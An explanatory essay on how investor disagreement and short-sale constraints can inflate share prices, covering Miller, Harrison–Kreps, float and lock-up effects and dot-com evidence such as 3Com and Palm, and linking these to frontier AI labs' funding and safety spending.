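# Investor disagreement, AI company valuations and the incentive to invest in safety

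## What does it mean that optimists set the price?

Investors have *heterogeneous beliefs* when they see the same facts but persistently disagree about what an asset is worth. Since the 1970s, economists have argued that such disagreement can raise a share's price when doubters have no easy way to bet against the company. The doubters simply don't buy, so the optimists' purchases set the price at a level that only optimists would pay.

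The idea matters for AI because opinions about AI companies differ widely and these companies need to raise a lot of money from investors. A *frontier lab* is a company that trains AI models among the most capable in the world, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Most of its spending goes on staff and *compute* (the chips, data centres and power it needs to train and run its models). Some goes on *safety work*, which is research, testing, staff and delay intended to prevent harm from AI models. If disagreement among investors changes the price of a lab's shares, it may also change how much compute the lab buys, how hard it competes with its rivals and how much care it takes.

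### Shares, float and lock-ups

A share is a small part of the ownership of a company. Its holder receives part of any profits the company pays out and can sell the share. The share price is what the latest buyer paid. The company's valuation is that price multiplied by the number of shares, so a trade in a tiny fraction of the shares changes the value assigned to all of them, including those whose owners have not traded for years.

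A young company raises money in funding rounds, by selling new shares privately to a small group of investors, typically venture capital funds and large technology companies. The price they agree on implies the valuation that newspapers report. An investor who thinks the price is far too high stays out of the round, and this has no effect unless so many others do the same that the company has to lower the price. Later the company may list on a stock exchange through an initial public offering (IPO), in which it sells shares to the public. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its IPO in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A listed company can keep selling new shares, and can also use its shares to pay staff or buy other firms.

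When a company lists, only some of its shares become free to trade, and their number is called the *float*. Founders, staff and early investors usually hold most of the rest, and a *lock-up* bars them from selling for a set time after the listing. Lock-ups can have exceptions. Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that Anthropic's staff could sell a tenth of their shares on the first day of trading.

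### Betting against a company

An investor who thinks a share is too cheap can buy it. One who thinks it is overpriced and owns none has to sell short, which means borrowing a share, selling it, and buying it back later to return to the lender. In an example from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Investor Bulletin* (updated September 2026), an investor borrows a share and sells it for $60. If the price falls to $40, the investor buys the share back and keeps $20, less costs. If it rises to $80, the investor loses $20 plus costs.

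Selling short is harder than buying. The short seller pays interest on the loan, owes the lender any dividend the company pays in the meantime, and has to keep collateral with the broker. A buyer at $60 can lose at most $60, while the short seller's loss has no limit, because a price can keep rising. InvestmentNews, a publication for financial advisers, also warns that the lender can demand the share back at any time and that the rules can change overnight, as they did in 2008 when the SEC banned the shorting of nearly 900 financial stocks.

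Because of these costs, a short seller's timing matters as much as their judgement. Suppose the $60 share rises to $120 before it falls to $40. The short seller was right about where the price would end, but at $120 they are down $60 a share, and the broker wants more collateral. If they cannot provide it, they have to buy the share back at $120 and take the loss before the price falls.

A *short-sale constraint* is anything that makes short selling impossible, costly or risky. Many funds' rules forbid short selling. Before a company goes public, its shares barely trade and there is hardly anyone to borrow them from, so shorting them is almost impossible for outsiders. Investors can also profit from a fall by buying put options, which give the right to sell a share at a fixed price, but only if someone is willing to sell them the options.

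### Miller's argument

The economist Edward Miller set out the consequences in his 1977 article "Risk, Uncertainty, and Divergence of Opinion". Investors disagree about what a share is worth, and each will buy only a limited amount because putting everything into one company is unwise. Those who value the share below its price would like to sell, but they own none and cannot sell short, so they do nothing. Every share must still have an owner. The price therefore falls until there are just enough buyers for all the shares, and it stops at the valuation of the least optimistic buyer needed.

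Suppose a thousand investors value a share at amounts spread evenly from $40 to $160, with an average of $100, and each can hold at most one share. If 250 shares are for sale, the 250 most optimistic investors will hold them. Their valuations run from $160 down to $130, and the price is $130. At a higher price some shares would go unsold, and at a lower one investors who had missed out would bid the price up. The other 750 think the share is overpriced at $130, but their opinion doesn't affect the price, which would be the same even if they thought the share was worthless.

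If 500 shares are for sale, the buyers have to include everyone from the most optimistic investor down to the middle of the range, and the price is $100, the average opinion. "Optimists set the price" is therefore shorthand for saying that the least optimistic shareholder sets it. The more shareholders the supply requires, the less optimistic that person is.

The effect of more disagreement also depends on the supply. If the valuations run from $20 to $180, the average stays at $100 and only the spread grows.

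| Shares for sale | Price if valuations run from $40 to $160 | Price if valuations run from $20 to $180 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | $130 | $140 |
| 500 | $100 | $100 |
| 750 | $70 | $60 |

In all six cases, the price is *m* + *d*(1 − 2*f*), where investors' valuations run evenly from *m* − *d* to *m* + *d* and there are enough shares for sale to satisfy a fraction *f* of the investors. Disagreement raises the price when *f* is below one half and lowers it when *f* is above one half.

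Miller thought that a company's shares are normally scarce relative to demand from optimists. Thousands of companies are listed and the typical investor owns shares in only a few, so a small minority of enthusiasts can hold all of any one company's shares. This argument is persuasive for a small firm, but a very large one needs far more buyers, or buyers with far more money, and some of them will have to be less optimistic.

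Some theorists use a more extreme version in which investors care only about expected returns and ignore risk (Werner 2026, *Understanding Speculative Bubbles*). The most optimistic group then buys everything, and the price equals its valuation. Miller's investors, by contrast, each want only a share or so, so the remaining shares have to go to the next most optimistic investors.

The price depends on the float because buyers must absorb only those shares, not every share issued. Suppose the company in the example has issued 1,000 shares, and founders and staff hold 750 of them under a lock-up. The float is 250, the price is $130, and the company's valuation is $130,000, although three quarters of the outside investors think that figure is too high. If the lock-up then ends for 250 of the restricted shares and their owners sell, the price drops to $100 and the valuation to $100,000, even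 though nobody has learned anything about the business or changed their mind.

Short selling also lowers the price, because it adds to the shares that somebody must hold. The lender still counts the borrowed share as part of a portfolio, and the person who bought it from the short seller owns it too. If one doubter in four borrows a share and sells it, the price of the 250-share company falls from $130 to $112. At that price there are 400 willing buyers and 600 doubters. Since 150 of the doubters sell short, the buyers hold the 250 original shares and the 150 borrowed ones. In this example, short selling by a quarter of the doubters removes more than half of the price's excess over the average opinion.

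Disagreement alone, then, is not enough to raise the price. *Bubbles and Speculation*, a set of lecture slides by Caballero at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shows this in a model where investors dislike risk and so want a bigger discount the more shares they hold. Half of them overestimate the payoff and half underestimate it by the same amount, so the average belief is correct. For example, ignoring interest, suppose the true expected payoff is $100, optimists expect $130, and pessimists expect $70. There is one share per investor, and each investor wants the price to be $10 further below the payoff they expect for every share they hold. With free short selling, the price is $90, the same as if everyone held the correct belief, because the pessimists' sales cancel the optimists' excess buying. If short selling is banned, the price is $110.

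The ban raises the price by $20 rather than the full $30 of the optimists' error. With the pessimists gone, each optimist has to hold two shares instead of one and wants another $10 discount for the extra risk. If each camp were wrong by only $5, the ban would change nothing, because pessimists who expect $95 would still want some of the stock at $90 and nobody would want to sell short. In Caballero's model, a short-sale constraint makes a difference only when disagreement is large compared with the reward investors want for bearing risk.

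### The objection from rational traders

Everybody in the market knows that short selling is difficult, so a sensible buyer should consider how many pessimists are missing and allow for their views. Diamond and Verrecchia (1987) developed this idea into the main objection to Miller in *Constraints on Short-Selling and Asset Price Adjustment to Private Information*.

Diamond and Verrecchia compare the market to a referendum in which people may vote yes or abstain, but may not vote no. If the motion still passes whenever yes votes outnumber no votes, the result favours the yes side. A sensible electorate would change the rule, for instance by requiring a fixed number of yes votes. Diamond and Verrecchia argue that traders make a similar adjustment when they decide what price to accept, and that Miller's analysis omits it.

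In their model, an asset is equally likely to turn out to be worth $1 or nothing. Some traders know which, while the rest don't and trade because they need cash or want to save. A dealer who can't tell the two kinds of trader apart sets each price at the asset's expected value given all the orders so far. In the paper's numerical example, somebody wants to trade in half of all periods, half of the traders are informed, and half already own the asset. With free short selling, the dealer values the asset at 75 cents after an order to buy, 25 cents after an order to sell, and 50 cents after a period with no trade.

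If short selling is banned, traders who have bad news but don't own the asset stop trading, and so do uninformed traders who would have sold short to raise cash. Quiet periods rise from a half to five eighths of all periods, and they are more likely when the asset is worthless. The dealer knows this and marks the asset down to 45 cents after a quiet period. A buy order still comes in a quarter of periods, and the dealer then values the asset at 75 cents. A sell order now comes in only an eighth of periods, and the dealer then values it at 25 cents. Weighted by how often each outcome occurs, the average value is 50 cents, the same as before the ban.

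The ban does make prices adjust more slowly, especially to bad news, because more of the trades it prevents would have reflected bad news. Prices therefore move more when the facts become public. If short sellers may instead trade but have to wait for the proceeds, those who wanted cash drop out and those with information stay. Each remaining short sale is then more informative, and prices adjust faster. Diamond and Verrecchia think this effect is unlikely to dominate in practice.

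The proof is sound, but it assumes that investors disagree only because some have information that others lack. Under that assumption, a trader who learned that another was pessimistic would treat the pessimism as evidence. Diamond and Verrecchia acknowledge that their result concerns differences in information, not differences in taste.

### What Miller's result needs

The investor who values the share at $130 only just decides to buy, and three quarters of the market has declined to pay that much. If she thinks the others are as well informed and careful as she is, she should conclude that her estimate is probably too high and lower it towards $100. Miller knew of this problem, which economists call the winner's curse. Even when estimates are right on average, the people who end up owning a share are disproportionately those who overestimated its value. The price can stay at $130 only if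 enough of these buyers fail to lower their estimates.

Miller's result can hold even with a fair number of thoughtful investors, but in this example it fails if they make up half the market. Suppose that a quarter of the thousand investors, drawn evenly from the whole range, correct their valuations all the way to $100 and the rest keep theirs. The price of each of the 250 shares falls from $130 to $120. If half of the investors correct their valuations, the price falls to $100, which eliminates the overpricing.

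Investors may have reasons to keep disagreeing, and Werner distinguishes three. Some investors hold fixed beliefs that no evidence changes. Others learn correctly from the evidence but started from different assumptions, so they will disagree until there is enough evidence to outweigh those assumptions. Werner finds this explanation more convincing than fixed beliefs. Still others interpret the same announcement differently, so that one takes a strong quarter as the start of a trend and another takes it as noise. In all three cases, an optimist can know that the doubters exist but think they are wrong, and so have no reason to pay less because the doubters are absent from the market. This seems to fit arguments about a new technology with a short record, where the people who disagree have mostly read the same material.

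The two theories also imply different later returns, which can be tested with data. If Miller is right, people who buy heavily disputed shares that are hard to short should do badly on average, as supply grows or opinions converge. If Diamond and Verrecchia are right, these buyers should do no worse than anyone else on average, though they should see sharper falls when bad news comes out. In Miller's theory, buyers pay no more than they think a share is worth, but the chance to resell it later to someone more optimistic can push the price above that.

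Disagreement and short-sale constraints can affect AI safety only if they raise the price of shares in frontier labs, or in the companies that fund them, above what investors would otherwise pay. The higher price must bring the labs money they would not otherwise have had, and that money must change how much compute they buy, how fast they push ahead of their rivals or how much safety work they do. Likewise, a large fall in prices matters for safety only if it reduces the labs' funding and so changes those same decisions.

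## Why would anyone pay more than they think a share is worth?

The chance to resell a share can push its price above everyone's valuation, including the owner's. *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations* (Harrison and Kreps, 1978) explains how this happens. A share's *hold-to-the-end value* to an investor is what they would pay for it if they could never resell it. The *resale option* is the right to sell it later to someone who has become more optimistic. Harrison and Kreps call investors' behaviour speculative when this option makes them willing to pay more than the hold-to-the-end value.

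### A $50 share that sells for $65

Suppose a share will eventually pay either $100 or nothing. Before then, news about the company will arrive, and it is equally likely to be good or bad. Type A investors think the news will reveal a lot, so they will put the chance of the $100 at 90% after good news and 10% after bad news. Type B investors think it will reveal little, so they will put the chance at 60% after good news and 40% after bad news.

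| | After good news | After bad news | Today |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's hold-to-the-end value | $90 | $10 | $50 |
| B's hold-to-the-end value | $60 | $40 | $50 |
| Price without short selling | $90 | $40 | $65 |

Suppose that each type has enough money to buy all the shares, that investors ignore risk and interest, and that nobody can sell short. The As outbid the Bs after good news, setting a price of $90, and the Bs outbid the As after bad news, setting a price of $40. Because good and bad news are equally likely, a share is worth $65 today. Every investor would value it at $50 if they had to hold it to the end, so the option to resell is worth $15.

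Both types are willing to pay $65. A plans to keep the share if the news is good and to sell it to B for $40 if the news is bad, when A will think it is worth $10. B plans to sell the share to A for $90 if the news is good and to keep it if the news is bad. Each expects to break even because the other will overpay, but they can't both be right. If A reads the news correctly, B overpays by $30 whenever the news is bad, which is half the time, so B loses $15 on average. If B is right, A loses the same amount by overpaying after good news.

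The $15 depends only on how differently the two types react. If the news moves A's valuation by *a* dollars in either direction and B's by a smaller amount *b*, today's price is 50 + (*a* − *b*)/2. Here *a* is 40 and *b* is 10. Short selling would remove the $15 if it pulled the price to the midpoint of the two valuations. The share would then sell for $75 or $25 after the news, and so for $50 today.

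Werner defines a speculative bubble as a price above every investor's hold-to-the-end value. The *speculative premium* is the gap between the price and the highest of those values. Miller's $130 share has no speculative premium, because its owners all value it at $130 or more. Such a bubble doesn't need a price that keeps rising or an asset that lasts forever. The $65 share, for example, pays out at a known date, and its premium disappears as soon as the news arrives.

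Werner also proves that any premium of this kind must exist from the first sale of the share, though it can disappear later. If some future event would push the price above everyone's hold-to-the-end value, today's buyers take that event into account and pay more now. The proof assumes that investors have considered every possible event, so a ban on short selling that nobody had imagined could still create a premium partway through a company's life.

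Harrison and Kreps assume that investors disagree about how likely each event is but agree on what the share price would be after each event, an assumption they call heroic. In the example, A has to know that B will pay $40 after bad news, and B has to know that A will pay $90 after good news. If each thought the other would pay $20 less than these amounts, neither would pay more than $55 today.

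With more rounds of news, each new owner also gets the option to resell, so small disagreements can add up. Caballero gives a formula for a share whose dividend *a* stays the same on average, but where each year's optimists expect the next dividend to be higher by a fraction *Δ* and then stop growing. At an interest rate *r*, the share is worth *a*(1 + *Δ*)/*r* to an optimist who never sells, but its price is *a*(1 + *Δ*)/(*r* − *Δ*) because each optimist expects to sell to next year's optimists.

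With a $1 dividend, an interest rate of 10% and a *Δ* of 2%, a correct valuation is $10, an optimist who planned to hold the share to the end would value it at $10.20, and the price is $12.75. If the interest rate is 5%, the optimist's value is $20.40 and the price is $34. Low interest rates increase the premium because they give distant resales more weight. The formula assumes that well-funded new optimists arrive every year forever, so it shows the direction of these effects more reliably than their size.

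### When one group is always more optimistic

Suppose instead that, depending on the news, A will put the chance of the $100 at 70% or 30%, and B at 80% or 40%. B is then more optimistic than A whatever the news. The share will sell for $80 or $40, so it is worth $60 today, the same as it is worth to B if B holds it to the end. B never expects to sell to A, so the option to resell adds nothing to the price. The price is still above the average valuation of $55, as in Miller's argument.

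Yet Harrison and Kreps found a case in which one group always puts a higher value on holding the share to the end, and the share still sells at a premium. In their example, the share pays $1 or nothing each period, and investors value a dollar next period at 75 cents today. Two groups disagree about how likely the next dividend is given the current one, and neither group changes its beliefs.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Price |
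|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a dividend next, after none | 1/2 | 1/3 | |
| Chance of a dividend next, after one | 1/3 | 3/4 | |
| Hold-to-the-end value after no dividend | $1.33 | $1.45 | $1.85 |
| Hold-to-the-end value after a dividend | $1.22 | $1.91 | $2.08 |

After a period without a dividend, group 1 will pay more for the share than group 2, even though group 2 has the higher hold-to-the-end value in both situations. Group 1 thinks a dividend is more likely next time than group 2 does, and it knows that group 2 will pay at least $1.91 once the dividend comes. Buying now and selling at the next dividend is therefore worth $1.75 to group 1, more than group 2's $1.45. Group 2 can then expect to sell to group 1 for $1.75 when the dividends stop, which raises what group 2 will pay after a dividend from $1.91 to $2.03. That in turn raises what group 1 will pay, and the price settles at $1.85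 after a period without a dividend and $2.08 after a period with one.

A premium can arise only if the group willing to pay the most to own the share until the next trade is not always the same. It can arise even when the same investors are always the most hopeful about the company's long-run future.

### Overconfidence, trading and volatility

Harrison and Kreps don't explain why their investors disagree. Scheinkman and Xiong (2002), in *Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles*, attribute such disagreement to overconfidence, which they define as believing that your information is more accurate than it is. In their model, two groups see the same dividends and the same two streams of news. Each group overrates the accuracy of a different stream and reacts more strongly to news in it, so the more optimistic group can change as news arrives.

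An owner sells once the other group's forecast is far enough above their own. If trading is free, they sell as soon as it is higher at all. The profit on each sale is then tiny, but the forecasts cross so often that the option to resell is still valuable.

When investors are more overconfident, the two forecasts differ by more and switch order more often, so there is more trading and the resale option is worth more. The option's value rises and falls with the gap between the forecasts, which makes the share price move more than the company's prospects do. The premium, trading volume and volatility therefore tend to rise together. The premium is also larger when the share's underlying value is more uncertain, and smaller but still positive when investors think the disagreement may suddenly end.

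Trading costs can break this link. Owners who have to pay to sell wait for a larger gap between the forecasts, so they sell less often but profit more from each sale. In Scheinkman and Xiong's numerical example, a tax of over 1.3% of the price reduces the premium and the extra volatility by only about 10%, while trading falls sharply. They suggest that this is why bubbles can form in housing, where buying and selling are expensive. Low trading volume alone is therefore weak evidence that there is no premium.

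Their example also shows how large the premium could be. They cite a psychology experiment in which volunteers gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer, but only 60% of the ranges did. If investors are that overconfident, and the news they disagree about is as noisy as the business itself, the premium is about eight times the typical yearly change in the share's underlying value. Scheinkman and Xiong acknowledge that ignoring risk may have inflated this figure. The figure also depends on the assumption that investors overrate market news as badly as the volunteers overrated their general knowledge.

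Investors who read the news correctly might not bring the price down. They would realise that opinions fluctuate more than the overconfident owners expect, which makes the option to resell worth more than those owners think. An unbiased investor could therefore pay more for a share than its current owner would, even with a slightly lower opinion of the company.

Splitting up a company can also raise its total price. Suppose a parent company owns the firm behind the $65 share and also a rival that pays $100 exactly when the first firm pays nothing. The parent is certain to receive $100, so nobody disagrees about its value. If the two firms were listed separately, each would sell for $65, for a total of $130. Scheinkman and Xiong use a case like this to show how a subsidiary can be worth more than its parent. So a company with a single uncertain business should have a larger premium than one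 whose businesses offset each other.

### Why a larger float shrinks the premium

Investors who ignore risk and never run out of money will buy any number of shares at the same price, so the float has no effect on the price in these models. *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles* (Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong, 2006) added investors who dislike risk.

In the example of the $65 share, suppose that half the investors are As and half are Bs, that there is one share per investor, and that each investor wants the price to be $10 lower for every share they hold. If only the As want to own shares after good news, each A has to hold two. The price is then the As' valuation of $90 less $20, or $70. With free short selling, it would be $65, the average valuation of $75 less $10.

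| Shares per investor | Price after good or bad news, no short selling | Price after good or bad news, free short selling | Amount the ban adds to today's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | $90 or $40 | $75 or $25 | $15 |
| 0.5 | $80 or $30 | $70 or $20 | $10 |
| 1 | $70 or $20 | $65 or $15 | $5 |
| 1.5 | $60 or $10 | $60 or $10 | $0 |

At 1.5 shares per investor, the As would have to hold three each after good news, so the price falls to $60. At that price the Bs no longer want to sell short, so the ban makes no difference. In the fuller model of Hong and colleagues, the gap between opinions varies in size, and one group owns all the shares only when the gap is large enough. A larger float requires a larger gap, which occurs less often. The premium therefore shrinks as the float grows, and shrinks fastest when the float is small. Turnover and volatility generally fall too, because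 the price more often follows the average opinion, which swings less than the most optimistic one.

Hong and colleagues also calculated what would happen if the float quadrupled after a lock-up while investors' willingness to bear risk stayed the same. They assumed that 80% of the initial price was overpricing, which could come from Miller's effect (one group is more optimistic from the start), the resale option, or both.

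| Source of the overpricing | Change in price | Change in turnover | Change in volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller's effect only | −22% | None | None |
| Half from each | −76% | −55% | −14% |
| Resale option only | −79% | −56% | −6% |

The 80% is an assumption, so the table can't show how overpriced any real share is, but it does show a way to tell the two effects apart. A larger float lowers the price in both cases. It also reduces how often shares change hands if buyers mainly hope to resell, but not if the same people are always the optimists.

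Share prices fall on the day a lock-up ends, which is odd because everyone knows the date in advance. Buyers who expected the extra shares to push the price down would wait, and the price would fall earlier. Hong and colleagues attribute the fall to buyers who foresee the date but misjudge how much the insiders will sell. Each group of overconfident investors thinks the insiders share its opinion, so the optimists, who own the shares, expect the insiders to keep most of theirs. But the insiders read the news correctly, are usually less optimistic, and sell more than the optimists expected.

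If both groups start with the same beliefs, the model gives a 50% to 75% chance that the price will fall on the day. Hong and colleagues report that about 60% of newly listed companies do worse than expected on that date. The range is wide, so this match only weakly supports the model. They also acknowledge that a larger float might lower prices for other reasons: short selling may become easier, or investors may learn that the companies are worth less than they thought.

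A study of China by Mei, Scheinkman and Xiong, described in the 2006 article, gives better evidence on float. From 1994 to 2000, several dozen Chinese companies had one class of share for domestic investors and another for foreigners, with identical rights. The domestic shares cost on average 400% more and changed hands five times as often. Companies with a larger float of domestic shares had a smaller price gap, and their domestic shares changed hands less often. Domestic investors had fewer other places to put their money, which may explain part of the price gap but doesn't obviously explain why trading varied with float.

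Werner also describes 18 Chinese companies that issued put warrants, a kind of put option, in 2005 and 2006. A rising stock market soon made the warrants almost worthless. People kept trading them at high prices anyway, and short selling was illegal. The warrants expired within two years, so hopes for the distant future can't explain what people paid.

### Buying with borrowed money

Optimists can set the price only while they have money to buy with, and borrowing gives them more. An optimist with $1,000 can buy ten shares at $100. If a lender will advance $50 against each share, the optimist can buy twenty with the same $1,000.

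Simsek (2013), in *Belief Disagreements and Collateral Constraints*, points out that the lenders are likely to be pessimists, who put a lower value on the shares the optimist offers as security. A lender who fears that the price could drop to $30 may lend only $30 a share, and the optimist can then buy only fourteen shares. Pessimists can hold the price down by lending less, even if they never sell short.

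How much optimists' borrowing pushes up the price depends on what they and their lenders disagree about. If they disagree about the chance of failure, the lender charges for a risk that the optimist thinks is small, so the optimist borrows less. If they agree about the chance of failure but disagree about how large a success would be, the loan seems fair to both, and the borrowed money pushes up the price.

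Debt can also make a later fall in the share price worse, as the economist John Geanakoplos argued in "The Leverage Cycle" (2010). After bad news, the optimists who borrowed the most lose the most, and lenders ask for more collateral. The optimists then have to sell to people who value the shares less, which pushes the price down further than the news alone would.

### Do the disagreements last?

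The weakest part of the Harrison and Kreps example is that each group is so certain of its beliefs that no evidence will change them. Similarly, Scheinkman and Xiong's investors never use past data to work out how accurate their favourite news is, though they could. If premiums required this much stubbornness, they might not last long in a market where people learn.

Morris (1995), in *Speculative Investor Behavior and Learning*, shows that a premium can exist even if everyone learns correctly. In his model, a share has the same unknown chance of paying a dividend in every period. One investor starts by treating every possible chance as equally likely, and the other starts with a standard alternative that gives more weight to very high and very low chances. After *s* dividends in *t* periods, the first investor estimates the chance of a dividend in the next period at (*s* + 1)/(*t* + 2),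 and the second estimates it at (*s* + ½)/(*t* + 1).

At the start, both investors put the chance of a dividend at one half. After one period with a dividend, the first raises this to two thirds and the second to three quarters. After one period without a dividend, they lower it to one third and one quarter. The second investor reacts more strongly, like A in the $65 example, and neither is unreasonable. Morris calculates that the starting price is 8% above what either would pay to hold the share to the end.

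This premium fades as evidence accumulates. After 60 dividends in 100 periods, the two estimates are 59.8% and 59.9%, which leaves almost nothing to gain from reselling. If investors learn in this way, the premium should be largest for companies with short records. Morris suggests it could explain why newly listed shares often start out overpriced.

But learning doesn't always end the disagreement. Werner notes that a premium can last indefinitely if investors' starting assumptions rule out the truth. Wu and Guo (2003), in *Speculative trading with rational beliefs and endogenous uncertainty*, argue that when conditions keep changing, people can hold different beliefs that all fit the data, even when there is plenty of it. A long record is then less useful, because much of it describes conditions that no longer apply.

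### What the theory predicts

If resale options raise share prices, investors should be able to observe the following:

- Overpriced shares change hands often, and their prices move more than news about profits can justify. Low turnover would suggest Miller's effect instead, unless trading is costly.
- Prices, turnover and volatility fall when the float grows, even without bad news about the business.
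- Prices tend to fall when a lock-up ends, especially if insiders sell more than outsiders expected.
- When short selling becomes easier, prices fall most for the shares that investors disagree about most.
- The premium is larger for young companies, and shrinks as they build up a record, provided that the record remains a useful guide to the future.
- A company with one uncertain business has a larger premium than a company whose businesses offset each other. Parts of a company can sell for more than the whole.
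- People who buy at a high premium and keep the shares earn poor returns on average. If the high price reflected only good prospects, their returns would be normal for the risk they took.

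## Did disagreement set prices in the dot-com bubble?

Between early 1998 and February 2000, shares in American internet companies rose more than tenfold. By the end of 2000 they had lost those gains. Most of the companies had listed recently, many had never made a profit, and lock-up agreements kept most of their shares off the market. If disagreement and short-sale constraints ever raise share prices, they should have done so in this period.

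Ofek and Richardson, in *DotCom Mania* (2003), argue that disagreement set prices in the dot-com bubble. They studied about 400 companies that Morgan Stanley classed as purely internet businesses. By February 2000 these companies accounted for 6% of the value of all listed American companies and 20% of the trading.

In an earlier version of the article, Ofek and Richardson calculated how much growth the prices required. Many of the companies were losing money, so Ofek and Richardson assumed that each was already as profitable, relative to its sales, as an older business of the same kind. Even on that assumption, the companies were priced at 605 times their yearly earnings. For that ratio to fall to a more normal 20 over ten years, earnings would have had to grow by 40.6% a year, and shareholders would still have earned nothing. Between 1951 and 1998, only about one company in fifty increased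 its earnings by more than 31.3% a year for ten years.

These prices show that buyers were optimistic, but they don't show why doubters failed to bring prices down. They also don't prove that the buyers were wrong. Pastor and Veronesi's *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2006) attributes the high prices to uncertainty about growth. The most useful tests avoid this problem because they don't depend on knowing what an internet company was really worth.

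### 3Com and Palm

In *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, Lamont and Thaler (2003) looked for cases in which the same asset had two prices. The best known involves 3Com, a profitable maker of network equipment, and its subsidiary Palm, which made hand-held computers. In March 2000, 3Com sold about 5% of Palm to the public and said it would give the rest to its own shareholders by the end of the year. The owner of one 3Com share would receive 1.525 Palm shares and keep a stake in 3Com's other business. After the first day of trading, the prices were as follows.

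| | Per 3Com share |
|---|---|
| Palm shares to be received: 1.525 at $95.06 each | $144.97 |
| Price of the 3Com share | $81.81 |
| Implied value of everything else 3Com owned | −$63.16 |

Across all of 3Com's shares, that valued the rest of the company at about −$22 billion, even though it was profitable and held more than $10 a share in cash and securities. Investors could have bought Palm through 3Com for less than $54 per Palm share and received the rest of 3Com for nothing, but others were paying $95 for Palm shares directly. The *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* both covered the discrepancy the next day, yet it lasted about two months.

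An investor who bought 100 shares of 3Com and sold 152.5 shares of Palm short would have taken in a net $6,316. When 3Com handed over its Palm shares, the investor could have returned them to the lender and kept the 100 shares in the rest of 3Com. The trade carried little risk apart from the chance that 3Com would cancel the handover. But Palm shares were hard to borrow, because only 5% of them were in the float, individuals held many of these, and brokers had generally agreed not to lend any immediately after the listing.

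Short selling of Palm grew slowly as lenders appeared, from 19% of the float in mid-March to 45% a month later and 148% in July. The figure could exceed 100% because the buyer of a borrowed share can lend it out again. As short sales added to the supply, Palm's price fell relative to 3Com's and the discrepancy disappeared, much as Miller's argument implies.

Option prices also suggest that Palm's shares were overpriced. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, and a put is the right to sell one at a fixed price. Buying a call and selling a put with the same fixed price and expiry date gives an investor the same gains and losses as owning the share. On March 17, when Palm traded at $55.25, an investor could use options to get those gains and losses until November for $42.62. People who bought the shares directly and didn't lend them out paid about 30% more than they needed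 to.

Lamont and Thaler found 18 cases between 1996 and 2000 in which a parent company sold less than a fifth of a subsidiary and promised the rest to its own shareholders. In six of them, all involving technology companies, share prices clearly implied a negative value for the rest of the parent. The six subsidiaries' shares fell 48% on average by the time of the handover or its equivalent, 33 percentage points more than their parents' shares. These cases show that obvious overpricing can persist when shares are hard to borrow, but not how common it was.

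The prices don't show that disagreement about Palm's business caused the mispricing. Someone who thought Palm was worth $95 a share should have bought it through 3Com, for $54. Lamont and Thaler conclude that Palm's buyers were irrational or didn't know about the cheaper alternatives.

The resale option is another possible explanation. Excluding trades by dealers, Palm's float changed hands about once every ten trading days. A buyer who plans to sell within two weeks cares about what the next buyer will pay for Palm. 3Com's shares were a poor substitute for that purpose, since they fell by 21% on the day Palm's rose from $38 to $95. *Stocks as Money* (Cochrane, 2002) compares the demand for shares like Palm's to the demand for cash, which people hold because it is useful for trading even though it earns little.

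### Could doubters bet against internet shares?

Few shares were as hard to borrow as Palm's. Ofek and Richardson compared internet companies with the rest of the market as of February 2000 to find out whether shares were hard to borrow across the sector.

| | Internet companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Average proportion of a company's shares sold short | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Average interest paid to short sellers | 4.33% | 5.41% |
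| Pairs of options whose prices conflicted with the share price | 36.0% | 23.8% |

The second row needs some explanation. Short sellers leave the cash from their sale with the lender and earn interest on it. When a share is scarce, the lender pays less interest. This made internet shares cost about one percentage point a year more to short than other shares, which would hardly deter anyone who expected the price to halve. Ofek and Richardson treat the lower interest as a sign that lenders were running out of shares. They point out that the shares of 46% of internet companies were among the hardest tenth of all companies' shares to borrow.

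*Options and the Bubble* (Battalio and Schultz, 2006) challenged the third row. Ofek and Richardson had compared option quotes from 4:02 p.m. with the share's last trade, which happened by 4:00 and sometimes much earlier. Internet share prices could move a lot in between, and dealers were not obliged to trade at their closing quotes.

Battalio and Schultz obtained minute-by minute quotes from the end of January to early June 2000 for 14 internet companies and 35 others. At first, 22% of the internet quotes seemed to offer a riskless profit. But nearly half of these profits required buying the share and selling it through options, which short-sale constraints don't prevent. Once they removed quotes at which investors could not have expected to trade, apparent profits of the kind that short-sale constraints might cause fell to 1.0% of the internet quotes. The figure for the whole sample was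 1.6%, so these apparent profits were less common for internet companies than for the others.

Selling short through options was also cheap, bringing in 99.6% as much as selling the internet shares themselves, or 99.4% for shares that were hard to borrow. Together, the 14 companies closely tracked an index of the internet sector, so an investor could have bet against the whole sector at a cost of about 0.2%. Battalio and Schultz conclude that short-sale constraints did not affect internet share prices. They suggest that investors didn't bet against the shares because the overpricing was much less obvious then than it is in hindsight.

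Their result is convincing for large, heavily traded companies, but it provides little evidence about companies like Palm. The data came from a dealer in the most active options, and only two of the 14 internet companies had shares that were ever hard to borrow during the period. Many smaller companies had no active options. Ofek and Richardson had short-selling data for 273 internet companies but usable option prices for only 114.

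A bet against a share can also be too risky to hold even when it costs little to place. According to an earlier version of Ofek and Richardson's paper, an equally weighted portfolio of internet shares rose by as much as 64% in one month during the 14 months before the peak. A rise like that could have forced short sellers out at a heavy loss before prices fell. If fear of such losses kept doubters away, they would have stayed out of the options market too. Share prices and option prices would then have been consistent, but both would have been too high.

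### Did the end of lock-ups cause the crash?

If a small float raises a share's price, the price should fall when a lock-up ends and insiders can sell. Ofek and Richardson tested this on 305 internet companies that listed between January 1998 and April 2000. On average, a company's shares lost 5.3% relative to an index of internet shares in the ten days up to the end of the lock-up, and another 3.3% over the next ten days. Insiders were still selling at about the same rate six months later, which may explain why prices continued to drift down.

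Ofek and Richardson also report a longer-term effect of about 35 percentage points before the crash. Of these, 26 points come from a drop in the shares' daily outperformance of the internet index, from 0.23% in the six months before their lock-ups ended to 0.01% in the six months afterwards. So for most of this period the typical share stopped outperforming other internet shares but didn't fall relative to them. The larger float could have caused this, but newly listed shares may also have had a strong run that would have ended anyway.

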